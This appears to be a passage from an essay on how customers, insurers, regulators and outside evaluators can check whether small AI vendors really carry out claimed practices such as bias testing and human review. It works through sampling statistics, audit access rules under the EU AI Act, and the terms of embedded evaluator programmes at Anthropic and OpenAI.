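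### Inspection or good intentions?

Most of this evidence fits two explanations. Inspection may make firms carry out policies they would otherwise neglect. Or inspection may be more common among firms that always meant to carry out their policies.

Suppose 100 vendors have a bias-testing policy, and 40 of them would test whether or not anyone checked. Fifty vendors volunteer for inspection, including all 40 of those. Even if inspection has no effect, 80% of the inspected vendors will test, compared with none of the others, and an inspector could mistake that difference for an effect of inspection. Choosing the 50 by lottery instead would put about 20 of the 40 in each group, so any large difference in testing between the groups would have to come from the inspections.

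Of the studies with results on actual conduct, only the Gujarat experiment assigned factories by lottery, so good intentions cannot explain why those under the new audit system polluted less. This makes it the best evidence that checking can change what firms do. But it tested more honest audits backed by a regulator that could close a factory, so it does not show that a customer's questionnaire or an auditor without such backing would have the same effect.

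The other studies narrow the choice but do not settle it. Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, so joining was a poor sign that a company meant to improve, at least where nobody checked. King and Lenox could not test what inspection would have added, because no member faced it. The diversity study comes closer to testing this, because the same workplaces changed after a compliance review, but an employer that was already changing might have drawn the government's attention.

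Short and Toffel found support for both explanations. Surveillance made follow-through more likely, but so did a good record and a commitment made without a threat. Because regulators do not choose at random whom to watch, the study may understate the effect of surveillance if they concentrate on the worst offenders, or overstate it if they concentrate on large facilities, which can afford more environmental staff.

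Inspection can also help people who already want to follow the policy. Suppose an engineer at the CV-screening vendor has been asking for three days in every release cycle to run the bias test, and has been turned down. If a customer will ask for the results in March, the engineer has a stronger case, and the head of data science can agree for a reason the chief executive will accept. At a vendor where nobody wants to run the test, the same request may lead only to a single test in late February, just before the results are due.

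## Which checks would work on a small AI firm or vendor?

A customer can give a vendor less chance to prepare by naming a past release and asking for its test result the same day. In the Gujarat back-checks, the road tests of Volkswagens and the leak of Delve's drafts, the party being examined did not choose what the examiner saw. Customers and authorities can check a small firm's AI policy in the same way, often in less than a day, if they can get access to the evidence.

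### Six claims and the traces they leave

When people follow a rule, they usually leave traces that nobody made for an auditor, such as a payment, a login or an automatic timestamp. The table shows how to check six common claims in AI policies and questionnaire answers against such traces. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long each check would take at a firm with 40 employees.

| Claim | Trace of real practice | Check that would find its absence | Who has access | Rough burden |
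|---|---|---|---|---|
| We keep an inventory of our AI tools | Payments and logins that match the list | Pick ten AI tools from card statements and login records, and look for each on the list | The firm, or an auditor with a contractual right | Half a day |
| We test every release for bias | A dated result for each version, stored with the code | Take version numbers from a customer's update history and ask for the results the same day | The vendor; customers have the version numbers | Half a day, plus three days to repeat one test |
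| A person reviews every decision | Time spent on each case, and some decisions that overrule the tool | Compare scores with final decisions, and slip in cases with obviously wrong scores | The employer, or the vendor if it hosts the tool | One to two days |
| Staff use only approved tools | Requests for new tools, and few visits to other chatbots in network logs | Search the logs and survey staff anonymously | The firm | Half a day |
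| We report incidents | A log that includes minor problems | Take ten complaints from customers and look for each in the log | The firm; customers have their own complaints | Half a day |
| We do not train on customers' data | Lists of training data with their sources, and logs of who copied what | Compare the logs with training dates, and plant invented records to look for later | The vendor; customers can plant records | Two days or more |

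Most of these checks start from an event and look for the record of it, because starting from the firm's own file would miss a lot. The CV-screening vendor that tested four releases and then stopped has four genuine results on file, and a checker who examined them would find nothing wrong. To find the 22 missing tests, the checker has to compare those results with a full list of releases. A customer already has most of that list because it received the updates.

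Human review is harder to check, because a recruiter who clicks "confirm" without reading anything still leaves a complete record. The recruiter's decisions can reveal the problem, though. If the tool's score is clearly wrong for 5% of applicants and a careful recruiter notices half of those errors, the recruiter would overrule about 12 of every 500 scores. The chance of overruling none of the 500 would be about three in a million. A record with no overruled scores means either that the tool makes fewer errors than assumed or that nobody is reading the applications. The employer can find out which by giving the recruiter ten invented applications with obviously wrong scores.

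The claim about training data is the hardest of the six to check from outside. A customer can add an invented applicant with a made-up former employer to its data, and later ask the vendor's chatbot about that employer. If the chatbot can identify the employer, the vendor has kept or used the data. If it can't, the vendor may still have trained on the data, because a model does not repeat everything in its training data. The test does not work on a tool that produces only a score.

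### How many records are enough?

If a firm skips a control in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly drawn records all show no lapse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one lapse is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the firm skips the control in 10% of cases, checking five records has a 41% chance of finding a lapse, and checking 25 has a 93% chance.

| Share of cases skipped | Chance that 5 records show a lapse | Chance that 25 records show a lapse |
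|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% |

A firm that skipped 45% of its cases would still produce five clean records about one time in 20. It would produce 25 clean records equally often if it skipped 11% of its cases.

The formula assumes a long list of cases, such as thousands of hiring decisions. For a short list, sampling is often unnecessary. At ten minutes each, a checker can review all 26 of the vendor's releases in a little over four hours.

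The formula also fails if the firm picks the records. A vendor that skipped 13 of its 26 tests still has 13 genuine results, and can hand over five of those at every check without ever revealing the gap. A random draw of five from all 26 would almost certainly include a skipped test.

Writing the records afterwards also makes the formula unreliable, because *p* includes only the lapses that a reader can see in the file. If the head of data science invents 22 results over a weekend, *p* falls to zero even though nobody ran a test. If a checker recognises half of all invented records, a true lapse rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the chance of finding a lapse falls below the table's figures, to 23% with five records and 72% with 25.

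Asking for records at short notice leaves less time to invent them, but a copy that the vendor cannot change is better protection. If the vendor emails each customer the bias test result on the day of the release, customers will notice a missing test within two weeks.

The checker also has to decide what to assume before looking. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compares its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If a customer presumes that the vendor follows its rule, five clean records leave that presumption standing, although a vendor that skips a tenth of its tests would produce them 59% of the time. If the vendor has to show with 95% confidence that it skips fewer than a tenth of its tests, it needs 29 clean records in a row from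 a long list. Small firms would find the second standard harder to meet, but it is the one that matches a claim such as "we always do this".

### Testing the tool instead of the file

Records cannot show that a rule achieves its purpose. The vendor that ran all 26 tests at the wrong cut-off has complete records, and only someone who runs the tool at the right cut-off will find the problem.

Cen and Alur compared what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. They found that auditors cannot tell how a finished system will behave from its training data, its training procedure or the design of the untrained model, because models that share all three can still differ greatly. They concluded that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. This access does not reveal the vendor's code, and auditors can repeat the same test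 after the vendor changes its model.

An employer that uses the CV-screening tool already has this access. It could submit past applications and compare the shares of men and women who score above its own cut-off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 11% and 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need applications from about 1,500 men and 1,500 women. A small employer would have to pool its applications with other customers' or make up test applications.

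A vendor could cheat on such tests by recognising the auditor's account and giving it a fairer version of the tool, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions when it detected a test. Cen and Alur are therefore wrong to write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. Submitting the applications through an ordinary customer's account, mixed with real ones, would make this kind of cheating much harder.

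Cen and Alur also acknowledge that black-box access cannot show whether developers follow good practices, such as testing every release. Those practices matter even if an employer reasonably cares only whether the tool treats its applicants fairly, because the vendor releases a new version every two weeks and the employer's result covers only the version it tested.

An auditor can run such tests or check tests the firm has run. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, write that running them may protect better against rubber-stamping, while checking the firm's evidence can save work at companies with internal audit teams. They based their procedure on the firm's evidence, partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves. All six authors have ties to BABL AI, which sells audits. The case for relying on the firm's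 evidence is weaker for a 40-person vendor with no internal audit team. Someone there would have to assemble the evidence specially for the auditor, and could tidy it up while doing so.

### Who could do the checking?

A customer's access to records depends on its contract. A useful audit clause would let the customer choose the records, receive them within a day or two, run its own test cases, and tell other customers if the vendor refuses. A large employer can insist on such a clause, but a firm of 30 accountants buying software from a large vendor usually can't. Several small customers could instead appoint one auditor and share the results, which the vendor might prefer to answering a separate questionnaire from each of them.

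Unlike purchasing officers, insurers lose money if a vendor's control exists only on paper, so they have a motive to check. But small premiums limit how much they can check. If a vendor pays €5,000 a year for cover, a one-day inspection costing €1,000 uses up a fifth of the premium. An insurer is therefore more likely to accept a completed form when it sells the policy and look at the records only after a claim. Even this late check could encourage honest answers if a false one allows the insurer to refuse to pay.

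Outside researchers can estimate how common a fault is by running the same test on many vendors' products, as they did with mobile apps. But they cannot see internal records, and a vendor's terms of use may forbid testing.

Employees know the most about what a firm actually does, but in a small firm a leak is easy to trace. At the CV-screening vendor, the engineer and the head of data science may be the only people who know that testing stopped. European Union law generally requires an internal whistleblowing channel only at firms with at least 50 workers, which leaves out this vendor. A tip is safer for the employee if it only tells a checker where to look. If the engineer suggests asking about June, the checker can request every result from May to July, and the missing files will prove the lapse without anyone's testimony.

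### What the law opens to inspection

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, the vendor of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation and logs and give them to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

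An authority therefore can't yet use these duties to obtain the CV-screening vendor's test records. Even when it can, an employer that wants to see them will still need a contract that allows it.

The Omnibus also extends the legal basis in data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help vendors whose privacy rules prevent them from collecting the data their bias tests need.

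American laws often require an assessment without giving outsiders access to the underlying records. California's privacy law, included in Cen and Alur's 2024 survey of audit laws, requires yearly cybersecurity audits and regular risk assessments from businesses whose data processing poses significant risks. Its section on risk assessments does not oblige a business to reveal trade secrets. New York City's hiring law gives applicants no right to see the data behind a published bias audit. State and federal authorities can demand more in an investigation, but they need a reason to open one.

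### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the largest AI developers began allowing much deeper access in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

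Such access takes a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with the 78 that the CV-screening vendor would need for a year of bias tests. Visits of that size to 1,000 small vendors every year would take more than 600 full-time evaluators. A small vendor would not need anything on this scale, because checking whether it ran its tests is much easier than answering the question METR studied.

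Evaluators can see more evidence than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. After Anthropic declined to share the unredacted report, Byrne (2026), chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for a confidential copy on 4 December.

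These terms were still better for METR than earlier ones. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers told NPR that the programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One of them pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

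The non-profit laboratory Transluce, one of the four organisations in the programme, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for a second organisation, Apollo Research, which cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

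Small firms can't afford resident evaluators, but they can copy one of the terms between Transluce and OpenAI. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A similar clause would cost a small vendor almost nothing. Customers would learn more from reading that an auditor asked for five test results and received three than from a certificate that doesn't mention the request.

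### Would more checks only produce more paperwork?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations then rearrange their work to produce evidence auditors can use. An AI policy is easy to audit in this way. If customers start asking for test records, a vendor may put more effort into its records than into its tests.

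Lam and colleagues cite another of Power's ideas, the "regress of mistrust". People who don't trust an organisation rely on its auditors, then begin to doubt the auditors and want someone to audit them too. SOC 2 audits follow this pattern, since the accounting profession reviews the auditors and specialists then recheck some of those reviews.

Paperwork also burdens small firms most. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That is 0.6% to 1% of revenue for a vendor with one product and yearly revenue of €4 million, but would be negligible for a company a thousand times larger with the same product. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing its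 duties has only delayed the problem.

A few random checks could reduce this burden if they replaced documents. Answering ten customers' questionnaires takes the CV-screening vendor 12 days a year. If those customers instead accepted one shared check that took half a day of the vendor's time, the vendor would save enough time for almost four bias tests. But a purchasing officer who wants a completed form as protection might ask for both, which would add to the vendor's work. Customers would have to agree in advance which questions the check replaces.

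Checks can also be infrequent. Suppose inspectors visit one vendor in five each year, chosen by lottery, and look at five random releases. A vendor that skipped 22 of its 26 tests has about a 20% chance of being caught in any year, and one that skipped a tenth of them has about an 8% chance. This catches serious neglect more often than occasional lapses, which is probably the right priority for firms with few staff. The visits would average a tenth of a day per vendor per year.

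Power's regress is less of a problem when other people can repeat the check. If one customer submits 3,000 applications to the tool and publishes the scores, another can submit the same applications to the same version and compare the results without having to trust the first customer. A check of records offers less protection because readers have to trust whoever looked at the file.

A rule takes just as much work to follow when it is easier to check. If the CV-screening vendor can't spare 78 days a year for testing, it could promise to test every fourth release, which would take about 20 days. Customers could check that promise just as easily, and the vendor would be more likely to keep it.
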